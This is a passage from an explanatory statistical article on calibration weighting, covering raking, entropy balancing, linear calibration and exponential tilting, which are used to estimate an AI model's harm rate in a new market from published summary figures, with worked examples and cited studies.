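where C is the covariance matrix under the current weights. In the example, λ starts at zero for both attributes, the slope is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the first step takes each λ to 0.2/0.22 = 0.909. This is the coefficient from the linear method, which amounts to stopping Newton's method after one step. The exponential weights at 0.909 overshoot and put 52.8% of sessions in each group. A second step lowers λ to 0.8045 and brings the shares to 49.99%. The third reaches 0.8047, the logarithm of √5, so the multiplier is 2.236 again.

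*FRESH* (2026), which adjusts patient-level models to published medical evidence, identifies entropy balancing with the raking case of survey calibration. It also identifies it with the weights used in matching-adjusted indirect comparison, a technique for comparing drugs from separate trials, and medical readers may know the method by that name. For margins of categories, raking and entropy balancing differ only in the algorithm used to compute the weights. Deville and Särndal report that raking may need 15 to 20 cycles where Newton's method needs 3 to 5 steps.

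Hainmueller's algorithm takes a shorter step when a full one would overshoot too far, and usually finishes within seconds. It needs more records than matched functions. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) points out that the standard solver fails with fewer records than constraints, because the covariance matrix is then unusable. A slower algorithm avoids the error message, but a sample that small usually cannot satisfy so many targets.

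### Negative and extreme weights

The change from 30% to 50% is small enough that every method gives reasonable weights. Suppose instead that each attribute covers 80% of sessions in the new market.

| | Weight, neither | Weight, one attribute | Weight, both | Weight in the "both" cell | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking or entropy balancing | 0.09 | 0.77 | 6.46 | 64.6% | 7.3% |
| Linear | −0.36 | 1.91 | 4.18 | 41.8% | 5.9% |
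| Linear, no weight below zero | 0 | 1 | 6 | 60% | 7.0% |

The linear method gives negative weights to half of the source sample, so each harmful session in the "neither" cell wrongly lowers the estimated harm rate. The 5.9% estimate is also impossible. If 80% of sessions have A and 80% have B, at least 60% must have both, so with the example's cell rates, the harm rate must be at least 7.0%. In this example, negative weights appear as soon as the two shares exceed two thirds.

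Exponential weights are always positive, but they can become very large. Here 100 sessions carry almost two thirds of the weight, and the ten harmful ones among them account for most of the estimate. One more or one fewer harmful session in that group would move the estimate by about 0.65 points. The problem looks worse in a real survey. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, raked a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men to match the US population by age, education, state and decade of marriage. The estimated share who kept their surname fell from 46% to 26%. Many of the weights were above 30, so each of those replies counted more than thirty average ones.

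Other distances avoid one problem or the other. The third row of the table comes from minimising the squared distance while forbidding negative weights, which also maximises the effective sample size. Wang and colleagues note that this version can set weights to exactly zero and so drop records, in this case 500 of them. Jean-Claude Deville privately suggested another function to Devaud and Tillé, F(u) = u + √(1 + u²). It is always positive, like the exponential, but grows only linearly for large u, so it is less prone to very large weights. Devaud and Tillé describe it as close to ideal, unlike either of the two most popular methods.

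Analysts can also limit the ratio of new weight to old and have the software find the best weights within those limits. Deville and Särndal suggest trying several pairs of limits and choosing one that gives suitable weights. If the limits are too tight, there is no solution. In the 80% market, the cell with both attributes has 10% of the sessions and needs at least 60% of the weight, so no cap below 6 can work.

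Cutting large weights down afterwards, instead of doing the search, can leave weights that no longer match the target market. Cutting the raking weight of 6.46 to 4 lowers the weighted share of each attribute from 80% to 73%. It also lowers the estimate from 7.3% to 6.4%, which in this case makes the model look better than it is. An analyst who trims weights should at least report the margins again afterwards.

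### When no weights fit

Sometimes no set of non-negative weights reproduces the figures. Each record's values for the matched functions define a point, and a weighted average of these points must lie within their convex hull, the shape they enclose, so targets outside it are infeasible.

In the full example, the points are the four corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so any pair of shares is feasible. Without the 100 sessions that have both attributes, only three corners remain, and the hull is the triangle where the two shares sum to at most 100%. Shares of 60% and 60% fall outside it because they require at least 20% of the market to have both attributes, and no session in the source sample does.

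Shares of 50% and 50% lie on the triangle's edge. The only solution gives zero weight to sessions with neither attribute. Entropy balancing computes weights as exponentials, which are never zero, so it can only approach this solution as the values of λ grow without limit. *FRESH* therefore requires the target to lie in the interior of the hull, which guarantees that the values of λ are finite. If a solver returns enormous values of λ or runs out of steps, the target is probably on the edge of the hull or outside it.

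Two figures can each be attainable and still conflict. A sample of people aged 40 to 55 can match the mean age of 47 reported for the Scottish colitis patients but not also their standard deviation of 18.5, because with that mean and age range the standard deviation can't exceed about 7.5.

The linear method needs extra care because it can use negative weights to give an answer even when the targets lie outside the hull. With three cells and targets of 60% for both A and B, it puts 60% of the weight on "A only", 60% on "B only" and −20% on "neither", which gives an estimated harm rate of 2.8%. If sessions with both attributes have the 10% harm rate of the original example, the true rate is at least 4.0%.

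The targets are linear equations in the weights, so a linear programme, which is a routine calculation, can determine whether any non-negative weights satisfy them all. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) runs this check when its solver fails to find exact weights, and permits approximate matching only if the check confirms that none exist.

Calibration sometimes fails because the population tables are inconsistent. Rounded age shares may add up to 99%, while the weights have to add up to 100%. Dropping one category from each table, or rescaling the table, fixes this. Two tables may also describe different populations, such as all residents and adults only. Both problems are worth ruling out before blaming the sample, and should be quick to check in the written record for each figure.

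If the figures are sound, one remedy is to relax the constraints. Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, describes a version that adds a penalty for missing each target to the squared distance:

minimise Σ (w_i − d_i)² / d_i + Σ_j (weighted total_j − target total_j)² / c_j

A small c_j makes the weights reproduce figure j almost exactly, while a large one allows more deviation. This is useful when the figures vary in quality, because a full census count can be matched closely while a rounded percentage from a market survey is allowed to vary within its margin of error. When no exact solution exists, El-Hay and Yanover likewise balance matching accuracy against closeness to uniform weights, with a setting that strongly favours accuracy.

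*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) gives a reason to consider a partial correction even when exact weights exist. It studies how to update a predictor trained in one population using subgroup averages from another. In its model of shift, random changes affect outcomes as well as covariates, and entropy balancing amounts to applying the full correction implied by the averages. A correction scaled to the strength of the shift and the noise in the averages does at least as well in large samples. However, the averages from the second population can include outcomes, and the paper's aim is better prediction, so it doesn't tell a developer how far to shrink an estimated harm rate.

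Relaxing the targets is the wrong response when a whole group is missing. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026), which estimates model performance from matched moments, moves an infeasible target to a point on the hull and continues. In the three-cell example, the closest point to (60%, 60%) is (50%, 50%), which gives the same misleading 2.5% as before. The result looks acceptable because no weight is negative and both shares are only 10 points off. El-Hay and Yanover treat unattainable targets as evidence that the coverage condition has failed. A developer should do the same, and find out which group is missing before relaxing any target.

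Merging categories can help if the missing group resembles the group it is merged with. A sample with no users over 80 cannot match a target of 3% for that group, but it can match the combined share of everyone over 70. The estimate then assumes that the harm rate among people over 80 equals the weighted rate among the sample's users in their seventies. This may be close enough for a recipe assistant, but probably not for one that answers questions about medicines, since people over 80 tend to take more of them.

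The last remedy is to narrow the claim to the people the sample covers. The sample can support a claim about users up to 80, which may be all the developer needs at launch. Narrowing the claim requires new target figures, because every other share must now describe the market without the excluded group. In the three-cell example, the developer could exclude sessions with both attributes, but computing the shares of A and B among the remaining sessions requires the share with both, which nobody has published. It may be quicker to recruit some testers from the missing group and label their sessions.

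### Software

Most of this takes a few lines of code. In R, the survey package's calibrate function does both linear calibration and raking, and Giordano and colleagues used it for the surname study. Devaud and Tillé also list the calib function in R's sampling package and CALMAR2, a set of SAS macros. For entropy balancing, there is an R package, ebal (described in its manual, Hainmueller and Lal, *Entropy Reweighting to Create Balanced Samples*), and a Stata package (described in Hainmueller and Xu, *ebalance*, 2013). Both packages can reweight a sample to match known characteristics of a target population, which is what the developer needs to do.

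Packages differ in how they respond to infeasible targets. Ferreira's weightflow, an R package from July 2026, warns about inconsistent margins and about target categories with no sampled records. The Python library empirical_calibration, from Wang and colleagues at Google, offers both entropy and squared distance. Its basic function reports whether the optimisation succeeded. A second function, maybe_exact_calibrate, automatically picks the smallest tolerance that yields a solution. An analyst who uses it without comparing the weighted averages with the targets may not notice that they differ.

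With any package, the analyst should save the weighted value of every matched figure next to its target, the smallest and largest weights, and the share of weight in each cell. Running both an exponential and a linear distance takes a minute more, and the analyst should also record a gap between the results like the one between 4.08% and 3.86%.

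## Calibrated inverse-probability weighting

Raking and linear calibration give harm rates of 4.08% and 3.86% from the same two shares, and it is hard to say which one's measure of distance is right. It is easier to argue about how the new market differs from the old one, and inverse-probability weighting starts with an assumption about that difference. The analyst models which population a record belongs to and derives the weights from that model. The ordinary version needs individual records from the target population, but a calibrated version needs only that population's averages.

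### Weighting by the odds of membership

Suppose for now that the developer does have unlabelled sessions from the new market, so the analyst can pool n source records with N target records and weight by the odds of belonging to the target. The pool contains about n × s(x) records with covariates x from the source and N × t(x) from the target, so the odds are

odds(x) = [N × t(x)] / [n × s(x)] = (N/n) × w(x)

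The odds are therefore the density ratio times a constant. As Steingrimsson and colleagues point out, this constant depends on how many records the analyst happened to collect from each population. The constant cancels when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

Statisticians call this inverse-odds weighting, because each weight is one divided by the odds of belonging to the source. *Transporting*, which explains how to apply trial results to new populations, describes it as the variant for two completely separate populations. It allows any well-behaved prediction method for the membership model. (In a survey, where the sample is part of the population, the weight is one divided by the probability of being in the sample.)

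Suppose the developer in the constructed example has 1,000 sessions from the new market, 250 in each cell. With equal numbers of records from each population, the odds equal the density ratios found earlier (0.5, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5), so weighting by them gives the correct harm rate of 4.0%.

With dozens of covariates, most cells are too small to count, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression instead. A simple one for the example is

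log odds(x) = α₀ + α₁A + α₂B

Fitting the membership model by maximum likelihood gives odds of 0.52, 1.19 and 2.72, and a harm rate of 4.14%. With these weights, each attribute covers 50.6% of sessions, compared with exactly 50% of the analyst's target records. The model has no term for the overlap between attributes, and maximum likelihood finds the parameters that best predict membership, whether or not the resulting weights reproduce the target shares. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2026), in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, add that even a correct model does not guarantee matching averages in a finite sample. They also warn of extreme weights for records to which the model assigns a very low probability of coming from the source.

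### Solving for the model from averages

An analyst cannot fit that regression to averages. The likelihood contains a term for every target record, and each term is a nonlinear function of the record's covariates, so averages such as the target population's mean age do not determine the sum. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, faced the same problem with volunteer surveys, where the likelihood includes a sum over everyone in the population, most of whom never took part. They replace that sum with one over a second, properly sampled survey that has individual records, which a developer with only a table of population shares does not have.

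Calibration avoids the likelihood. Weighting by w(x) turns a source average into a target average for any function of the covariates, including the matched functions. So if π(x; α) is a model for the density ratio with unknown parameters α, the analyst can look for the α that satisfies

(1/n) Σ π(x_i; α) = 1

(1/n) Σ π(x_i; α) Φ(x_i) = m

Each equation uses only source records on the left-hand side and known averages on the right. K published figures give K + 1 equations, one for each figure plus the first equation, which holds whatever the figures are.

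In the example, we can set π = exp(α₀ + α₁A + α₂B), which has the same form as the logistic regression. Three equations determine the three parameters and give weights of 0.53, 1.18 and 2.64. These are the raking weights, so the harm rate is again 4.08%. The weights match for any data because entropy balancing always produces weights proportional to exp(λ·Φ(x)). He, Lin and colleagues (2026) state in *Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning* that such weights correspond to a logistic membership model whose log odds are linear in the matched functions.

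Entropy balancing therefore assumes that, in the market, being over 60 multiplies the density ratio by the same factor for native and non-native speakers, even if the analyst chose the method only to keep the weights close to uniform. In the market with a 25% overlap, the true factors are 2.5 for native speakers (from 0.5 to 1.25) and 2 for non-native speakers (from 1.25 to 2.5). The log-linear model has to use one factor for both, and the fitted value is 2.236. The error is small, so the estimate is off by only 0.08 points.

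Linear calibration instead assumes that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the density ratio. It gives 0.909, where the true additions are 0.75 and 1.25. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (Morikawa, Komukai and Hattori, 2025) makes the general point that choosing the distance function is in effect choosing a model for the density ratio. An analyst can then ask which model better describes the market, though two published shares may not be enough to answer.

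*nonprobsvy* (2025), an R package for survey samples not drawn at random, fits the model by maximum likelihood unless the user asks for calibration. In its worked example, the unweighted estimate is 66%, maximum likelihood gives 72.2% and calibration gives 70.4%. Calibration matched the covariates much better, but its standard error was slightly larger.

### The same weights in drug comparisons

Drug companies face a similar problem when they ask a health system to pay for a new treatment, because a company has patient records from its own trial but only published averages from a competitor's. In 2010, Signorovitch and colleagues proposed reweighting the company's patients until their averages match those of the competitor's trial, then comparing outcomes. They called this matching-adjusted indirect comparison and applied it to two psoriasis drugs, adalimumab and etanercept.

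The method models which trial a patient belongs to, as *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) explains, whereas the usual medical use of such models is to predict which treatment a patient receives. To fit the model, the analyst subtracts the published averages from each patient's values, so that c_i = Φ(x_i) − m, and finds the γ that minimises

Q(γ) = Σ exp(γ·c_i)

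As in the dual problem for entropy balancing, the weighted averages equal the published ones at the lowest point.

Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments*, proved that these weights are the same as the entropy balancing weights. Entropy balancing minimises the logarithm of Q, minus a constant, and neither taking the logarithm nor subtracting a constant changes where the minimum is. The proof explains why several earlier simulation studies found no difference between the two methods.

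The medical literature uses these weights for two kinds of comparison between trials. If both trials include a common treatment, such as a placebo, the analyst can compare each drug's advantage over it, and the weights have to account only for characteristics that alter the size of that advantage. Without a common treatment, the analyst compares the outcomes themselves and must assume that the weights account for everything that predicts the outcome and differs between the trials. Phillippo and colleagues call this a much stronger assumption, and a developer who estimates an absolute harm rate in a new market needs it too. Phillippo and colleagues also cite simulations in which regression-based methods often did better than matching-adjusted comparison, and some in which the matching increased the bias.

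He and colleagues compared weights from individual target records with weights from averages. They wanted to predict, from a mid-stage drug trial, the chance that a larger trial in a different population would succeed. When the populations differed only in means and variances, the weights from averages did best. In another simulation, the distribution of one covariate changed shape while its mean and variance stayed the same.

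| Information about the target population | Median estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| None (no adjustment) | 0.544 |
| Means and variance | 0.553 |
| Means, variance and the shares in four ranges | 0.671 |
| 200 individual records | 0.696 |
| Benchmark with no shift | 0.748 |

Matching the mean and variance barely helped because neither had changed. Adding the four shares achieved most of the improvement possible with individual records. This is encouraging for a developer who can get an age table with several bands, and a reason to seek one rather than rely on a mean age.

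He and colleagues also applied the weights to a real lupus drug, anifrolumab. The adjustment lowered the estimated chance of success from 92% to 43%, and the larger trial failed. But they lacked the patient records from the earlier trial and had to reconstruct them from published summaries, so they partly assumed how patient characteristics related to outcomes. We also can't tell from one failed trial whether 43% was the right probability.

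### Separating the model from the published figures

With entropy balancing, a term can enter the membership model only if its target average is known. Nobody has published how age and language overlap in the new market, so the model can't include an interaction between them. Sheng and colleagues remove this restriction, and their model may contain any terms as long as the number of parameters, d, is no more than K + 1.

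First the analyst chooses a form for π(x; α) from what is known about the two populations. It might include an interaction and omit an attribute whose share hardly differs between them. If d is less than K + 1, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no α satisfies them all exactly. One reason is chance. The source sample is a random draw from the source population, so its own averages are slightly off. The method therefore gives every source record a second weight, q_i, which starts at 1/n and can move a little to absorb the discrepancy. The problem is to

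minimise Σ n q_i log(n q_i)

subject to q_i > 0, Σ q_i = 1, Σ q_i [π(x_i; α) − 1] = 0 and Σ q_i π(x_i; α) [Φ(x_i) − m] = 0

This is called exponential tilting. The q_i describe the source population, and π reweights it to match the target population. The estimated harm rate is Σ q_i π(x_i; α̂) y_i, where α̂ is the solution for α.

If the published averages come from a sample of N people, they are slightly off too. The method then replaces m in the constraints with adjusted averages φ, and adds a penalty for moving away from the published values:

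(N/2) × (m − φ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (m − φ)

V is the covariance matrix of the matched functions in the target. The analyst estimates it from the source records, weighted by an initial fit of the model. A large N keeps φ close to m. Sheng and colleagues show that adding the same penalty to entropy balancing generally biases the estimate. Entropy balancing keeps its weights close to uniform, so with the penalty it would pull φ towards the source averages whenever the populations differ. Their own method only needs the q_i to stay close to uniform, which they can do however much the populations differ.

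The search for α and φ may have more than one local solution. Sheng and colleagues recommend trying several starting points and list failure to converge as a possible sign of poor coverage or a wrong model. If the model is log-linear in all the matched functions, then d equals K + 1, every q_i stays at 1/n, and the estimate equals the entropy balancing estimate.

### A test with few degrees of freedom

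The spare equations provide a check on the model. After finding α̂, the analyst computes how far the K + 1 equations are from holding when all source records count equally. Call this list of gaps h. The test statistic is

T = n × hᵀ W⁻¹ h

where W measures how much the gaps would vary by chance, given sampling error in both the source records and the target figures. If the model is right and the samples are large, T follows a chi-square distribution with K + 1 − d degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level.

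When d equals K + 1, the model can normally satisfy every equation exactly. T is then zero whether the model is right or wrong, so the test has no power. This is always the case for entropy balancing, so a perfect match to the published figures is no evidence that its membership model is correct.

The test can miss a wrong model even when there are more equations than parameters. In the example, the two published shares give three equations, and each model in the table has two parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom.

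| Model for the log density ratio | Fit to the published shares | Implied overlap | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ + α₁A | B can't exceed 33%; target is 50% | – | – |
| α₀ + α₁(A + B) | Exact | 26.4% | 4.08% |
| α₀ + α₁(A × B) | Exact | 35.7% | 4.64% |

The test would easily reject the age-only model, given 1,000 records and reliable target shares. It can't distinguish between the other two, since T is zero for both. The A + B model gives both attributes the same effect and reproduces the raking weights. The A × B model describes a market where only the group with both attributes has grown, as might happen if many of the older users were immigrants. It gives sessions from that group a weight of 3.57 and all others 0.71. If the true overlap is 25%, both weighting models are wrong, and with a limit of 4.5% the choice between them would determine whether the AI model passes.

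The exact tie comes from the symmetry of the example, but other wrong models can fit in less symmetrical markets. Even a model with no more than K + 1 parameters may not have a unique solution. A model with both A + B and A × B has three parameters for three equations, but the equations for A and B are identical in this example, so infinitely many solutions fit and the software's answer could depend on its starting point.

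### What the simulations found

Sheng and colleagues tested their method on simulated populations with one continuous covariate, x₁, and two yes/no covariates, x₂ and x₃. The published target figures were the averages of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁², so there were five equations. In the hardest scenario, membership depended on x₁, x₂ and their interaction. The interaction also had a strong effect on the outcome, but the published figures did not include its average. These results are for a yes/no outcome, from 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 records on each side.

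| Method | Bias | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | −0.052 | 10.3% |
| Entropy balancing | −0.019 | 76.3% |
| Correctly specified model | 0.000 | 94.6% |

Entropy balancing removed more than half of the bias, but the remaining 1.9 percentage points didn't shrink with more data. With 500 source and 250 target records, the bias was almost the same, at −0.018, and 88.0% of the intervals contained the truth. The larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so fewer of them contained the truth. When the interaction had a weaker effect on membership, the bias fell to −0.014 and coverage rose to 83.8%.

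The size of the bias doesn't carry over directly to rare harms. The standard error of the unweighted estimate suggests that the simulated outcome occurred in roughly half of the records. For a harm rate of 4%, an absolute error of 1.9 points would be nearly half the rate itself.

The better model could estimate the interaction without its average because it left out two other terms, x₃ and x₁², assuming that they had no effect of their own on membership. Their published averages could then be used to estimate the interaction, since both terms are related to it in the source data. Sheng and colleagues generated the simulated data so that this assumption was true, and they gave the method the correct model. A developer would have to justify the assumption from knowledge of the market. In further simulations with a wrong model, the new method had about as much bias as entropy balancing, and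 its intervals also contained the true value too rarely.

When the log density ratio was linear in the published functions, both methods worked well. If it depended on only some of those functions, a model restricted to them gave more precise estimates. When only x₁ affected membership, the variance of entropy balancing was 1.08 to 1.61 times that of the restricted model, depending on the sample sizes and on whether the outcome was continuous or yes/no.

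### The breast cancer application

Sheng and colleagues also used records from a large US cancer registry. The source sample was 3,140 breast cancer patients diagnosed in 2010, with a median household income above $75,000. The target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015, with a median household income below $40,000. The researchers estimated the target group's mortality at each month from 1 to 24 using only seven summary figures, and could compare the estimates with the actual deaths recorded in the registry.

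Age differed most between the groups, with 54.6% of source patients and 64.5% of target patients aged 60 or over. Mean tumour size was 17.9 mm in the source and 18.9 mm in the target. The shares for cancer stage and three tumour markers differed by no more than two percentage points.

Entropy balancing brought the mortality estimates closer to the true values, but they were still off. Sheng and colleagues then built a model from tumour size, its square, age, stage and one of the markers, and considered three interactions with tumour size. The test rejected the interactions with stage and with the marker (p below 0.01 for both) but not the one with age (p = 0.26). With the age interaction, the estimates were close to the target group's actual mortality, which lay within the 95% intervals.

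This shows that the method can work on real data and that the test can rule out some models. The evidence for the chosen model is weaker than the close match suggests. Seven figures give eight equations and the model has seven parameters, so the test had one degree of freedom. A p-value of 0.26 means only that this one check found no clear conflict. The mortality estimates for the 24 months aren't independent confirmations, because a patient who dies in month 3 counts as dead in every later month.

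Sheng and colleagues took the gap after entropy balancing as a sign that the method's membership model might be wrong. They could see the gap only because they had the target outcomes, which a developer would not have before launch. The gap could also have arisen because poorer patients received later or worse treatment for the same kind of tumour, which would violate the covariate shift assumption. Adding an interaction might happen to compensate for this violation, but the test uses only covariates, so it couldn't detect the violation.

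### Adding a model of harm

An augmented estimator combines the weights with a model r̂(x) that predicts harm from the covariates. With weights that add up to 1, it is

Σ w_i [y_i − r̂(x_i)] + (1/N) Σ r̂(x_j)

The second sum uses the target records to predict the target harm rate. The first sum corrects that prediction using the harm model's errors on the reweighted source records. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the weights or the harm model is right, a property called double robustness.

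*Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures* (Murali, Barnatchez and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination, with exponential weights and a flexible outcome model, to study lung infections in cystic fibrosis patients. Its data include covariates for every patient visit, so the researchers can compute both sums. A developer with only averages can compute the first sum but generally not the second.

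The exception is a harm model that is linear in the matched functions, r̂(x) = β₀ + β·Φ(x). Its target average is β₀ + β·m, which uses only published figures. But calibration weights reproduce m exactly, so the weighted average of r̂ over the source records is also β₀ + β·m. The two averages cancel, so the harm model that the developer can use doesn't change the estimate from the weights alone, Σ w_i y_i.

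A logistic harm model, or one with an interaction, could add something, but its target average depends on how the covariates occur together. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar suggest simulating perhaps 1,000 target records from the published averages, borrowing the shapes of the distributions and the correlations from elsewhere. In the constructed example, if the harm model uses the four cell rates, borrowing the slight correlation between A and B from the source sample gives a simulated overlap of about 26.2% and an estimate of 4.07%. Assuming that A and B are independent gives an overlap of 25% and an estimate of 4.0%. The harm model fits every source cell exactly, so the first sum is zero in both cases and the weights can't correct a mistaken overlap.

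Campbell and Remiro-Azócar tested their augmented estimator on 10,000 simulated datasets for each scenario and sample size, with the membership model, the outcome model, both or neither misspecified. It was doubly robust and more precise than weighting alone. The estimator had individual target records in these simulations, so the results don't show how it performs when the analyst has to construct them.

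Morikawa and colleagues have a doubly robust estimator that needs only summary figures from the other population. But it uses those figures to improve an estimate for the population whose records the analyst already holds, which is a different problem. It also needs the other population's average outcome, which for the developer is the unknown harm rate.

A local partner with individual records could supply the missing sum. The developer would send the harm model to the partner, who would run it on each record and return only the average prediction. That average is another moment of the target population, and it lets the developer use the augmented estimator without any record leaving the partner.

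## Choosing which figures to match, and when the estimate is right

A weighted sample can match every published figure and still give the wrong harm rate. For example, raking and linear calibration can match the same figures but give different harm rates for the new market, in which case at least one is wrong. Whether an estimate is right depends on how the matched functions relate to harm, or to the difference between the two markets.

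### Conditions for a right answer

In large samples, and with accurate target figures, entropy balancing gives the true target rate if these conditions hold:

1. The covariate shift assumption holds.
2. The source sample meets the coverage condition.
3. Either the harm rate at given covariates is linear in the matched functions, r(x) = β₀ + β·Φ(x), or the log density ratio is, log w(x) = a₀ + a·Φ(x).

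The third condition is needed because only averages are available. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved that either half of this condition is enough. They reweighted an untreated group to resemble a treated one, which correspond here to the source sample and the target population. Sheng and colleagues give the same result for when only summary figures from the target are available.

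The covariate shift assumption is more plausible when x includes more of the things that affect harm. In the surname survey, as Giordano and colleagues note, it is plausible only to the extent that age, education, state and decade of marriage account for a woman's decision about her surname. A developer who records only age and language makes a stronger assumption than one who also records what people ask about.

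### The proof

In a very large sample, entropy balancing gives a record with covariates x the weight

π(x) = exp(λ·Φ(x)) / E_source[exp(λ·Φ(x))]

where λ takes the value that makes E_source[π(x)Φ(x)] equal to the target averages m. These weights average 1. They depend only on x, so the estimate E_source[π(x)y] equals E_source[π(x)r(x)].

Suppose the harm rate is linear in Φ. The estimate is then

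E_source[π(x)(β₀ + β·Φ(x))] = β₀ + β·m

The true target rate is the average of β₀ + β·Φ(x) over the target population, which is also β₀ + β·m.

Suppose instead that the log density ratio is linear in Φ. Then w(x) has the same exponential form as π(x), averages 1 over the source and reproduces m. Only one set of exponential weights can do this, because the dual problem has a single minimum. So π(x) = w(x), and weighting by w(x) gives the target rate.

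The argument for a linear harm rate works for any weights that depend only on covariates and reproduce m, including the linear method's negative weights. It doesn't require the exponential form, so the choice of distance doesn't matter here. The other argument applies only to entropy balancing.

We can also work out the error when neither half holds. Both π and w average 1 and reproduce m, so they give the same average for any linear function of Φ. Subtracting such a function from r(x) therefore changes nothing, and

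estimate − truth = E_source[(π(x) − w(x)) × (r(x) − β₀ − β·Φ(x))]

for any choice of β₀ and β. The first bracket is the error in the weights, and the second is the part of the harm rate that a straight-line formula misses. If either is zero everywhere, the estimate is right. If both are small, their product is smaller still.

The term "double robustness" makes this sound safer than it is. With individual records from both populations, an analyst can put different terms in the two models, so one may be right when the other is wrong. With summary figures, both models must use the same published list. If an interaction affects both harm and how the markets differ, and nobody has published its average, both models will be wrong. Zhao and Percival cite earlier work in which a doubly robust estimator made the bias worse in that situation.

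### What the missing overlap does

The harm rates in the four cells of the example fit the formula

r = 1% + 1% × A + 2% × B + 6% × A × B

The last term is the interaction. Without it, sessions with both attributes would have a harm rate of 4% instead of the actual 10%.

Suppose the rate in that cell really were 4%. Harm would then be linear in A and B, and the new market's rate would be 1% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5% for every joint distribution with these two shares. Raking and linear calibration would both give 2.5% as well, and the developer wouldn't need the overlap at all. At 10%, the new market's rate is

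2.5% + 6% × overlap

| Overlap in the new market | Rate if the "both" cell has 4% harm | Rate if it has 10% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 22.7% (from linear calibration) | 2.5% | 3.86% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 26.4% (from raking) | 2.5% | 4.08% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

So the two methods disagree only because their weights imply different overlaps. Each implied overlap is a guess, which we can express as an odds ratio. In the source sample, the odds that an over-60 is a non-native speaker are 100 to 200, or 0.5. For younger users they are 200 to 500, or 0.4, so the odds ratio is 1.25. Raking multiplies whole rows and columns of the table, so it leaves this ratio at 1.25 whatever the new shares are. It gives exactly the right answer if age and language are related in the new market as they were in the old one. An overlap of 25% would make the odds ratio 1, and linear calibration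 implies about 0.69. A demographer who knows the country's immigration history might have a decent idea which of these ratios is closest to the truth.

If the harm rate is additive, the estimate can be correct even when the sample is missing a whole cell. Without the 100 sessions that have both attributes, the estimate was 2.5%. This is correct if the missing cell has a 4% harm rate, but 1.5 points too low if the rate is 10% and the overlap is 25%. We can't tell which case holds from the remaining 900 sessions, so I would not rely on additivity to fill a gap in coverage without other evidence.

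Matching only the margins sometimes balances an unpublished interaction too. Giordano and colleagues compared raking with multilevel regression and poststratification, which models the survey answers and averages the predictions over the population. Although both methods adjusted only for the separate margins, raking balanced the combination of education and decade of marriage, while the other method left it substantially unbalanced. The researchers had the detailed population data needed to check this, but the developer usually doesn't.

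### Matching for a whole class of models

Amoukou and colleagues reach a similar condition without assuming covariate shift. They assume instead that some single model would do reasonably well in both populations, and ask which functions an analyst has to match for the weighted error rate to be close to the true one.

Let h be the developer's classifier, and let g be the model of the same class (say, decision trees) with the lowest total error on the weighted source and the target. The argument has three steps.

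First, the error rate of h in the target differs from the share of target cases on which h and g disagree by at most g's own error rate there. This is the triangle inequality: if g is right about a case, h is wrong exactly when it disagrees with g. The same holds in the weighted source. Next, suppose that every pattern of disagreement between two models of the class is a linear function of Φ. Matching the averages of Φ then makes h and g disagree equally often in the two populations, by the same one-line argument as for a linear harm rate. Putting these together,

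|true error − estimated error| ≤ error of g in the weighted source + error of g in the target

Amoukou and colleagues call Φ "aligned" with the class when this linearity holds. The analyst doesn't have to recover the density ratio or find g.

In practice, though, the theorem is more useful for choosing what to match than for bounding the error. If the best shared model errs on 2% of cases in each population, the right-hand side is 4 points, which is not much use with a limit of 5%. The developer also can't compute it without labels from the target. The paper notes that it falls to zero under covariate shift if the class contains the common labelling rule, but this assumes the covariates fully determine the label. In the example, sessions with the same two attributes are sometimes harmful and sometimes not.

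Exact alignment also requires many figures. For linear models with squared loss, Φ has to contain every covariate, every square and every product of two covariates. With ten covariates, that makes 65 averages, 45 of them averages of products, which published tables seldom include. For decision trees, exact alignment requires the population share of every region that could be a leaf of some tree, which is infeasible.

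Approximate alignment is more realistic. If every disagreement pattern is within η of some linear function of Φ, matching leaves a gap of at most 2η from this source. The same reasoning applies to harm. Under covariate shift, if r(x) is never more than half a point from some linear function of Φ, then positive weights that reproduce m give a rate within one point of the truth. A developer who wants one model's harm rate needs only this condition on r(x), and can ignore how other models in the class might disagree.

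### Equal means, different populations

Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which matching simple averages fails. In the target, half the cases have x = −2 and half have x = +2. In the weighted source, half have x = −1 and half have x = +1. Both means are 0, so they match exactly. But two classifiers that answer "yes" above thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5 disagree on half of the target cases and none of the source cases. With thresholds of −1.5 and 1.5 the gap is larger, because the classifiers disagree on all of the source cases and none of the target cases.

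The weighted source has no cases at −2 or +2, but the same error can occur even when the source covers every value in the new market. Suppose a source sample has equal numbers of users aged 25, 35, 55 and 65, and the new market has only 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds, in equal numbers. The mean age is 45 in both, so entropy balancing on mean age leaves every weight at 1. If the harm rate is 9% at age 65 and 1% at the other ages, the estimate is 3%, but the true rate is 5%.

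Matching the share of users over 60 would have fixed this. That share is 25% in the source and 50% in the market, and the harm rate is constant on each side of 60, so matching the share alone gives an estimated harm rate of exactly 5%. Age bands can therefore help where a mean age doesn't, as the four range shares did in He and colleagues' drug-trial simulations.

### Binned features and binned scores

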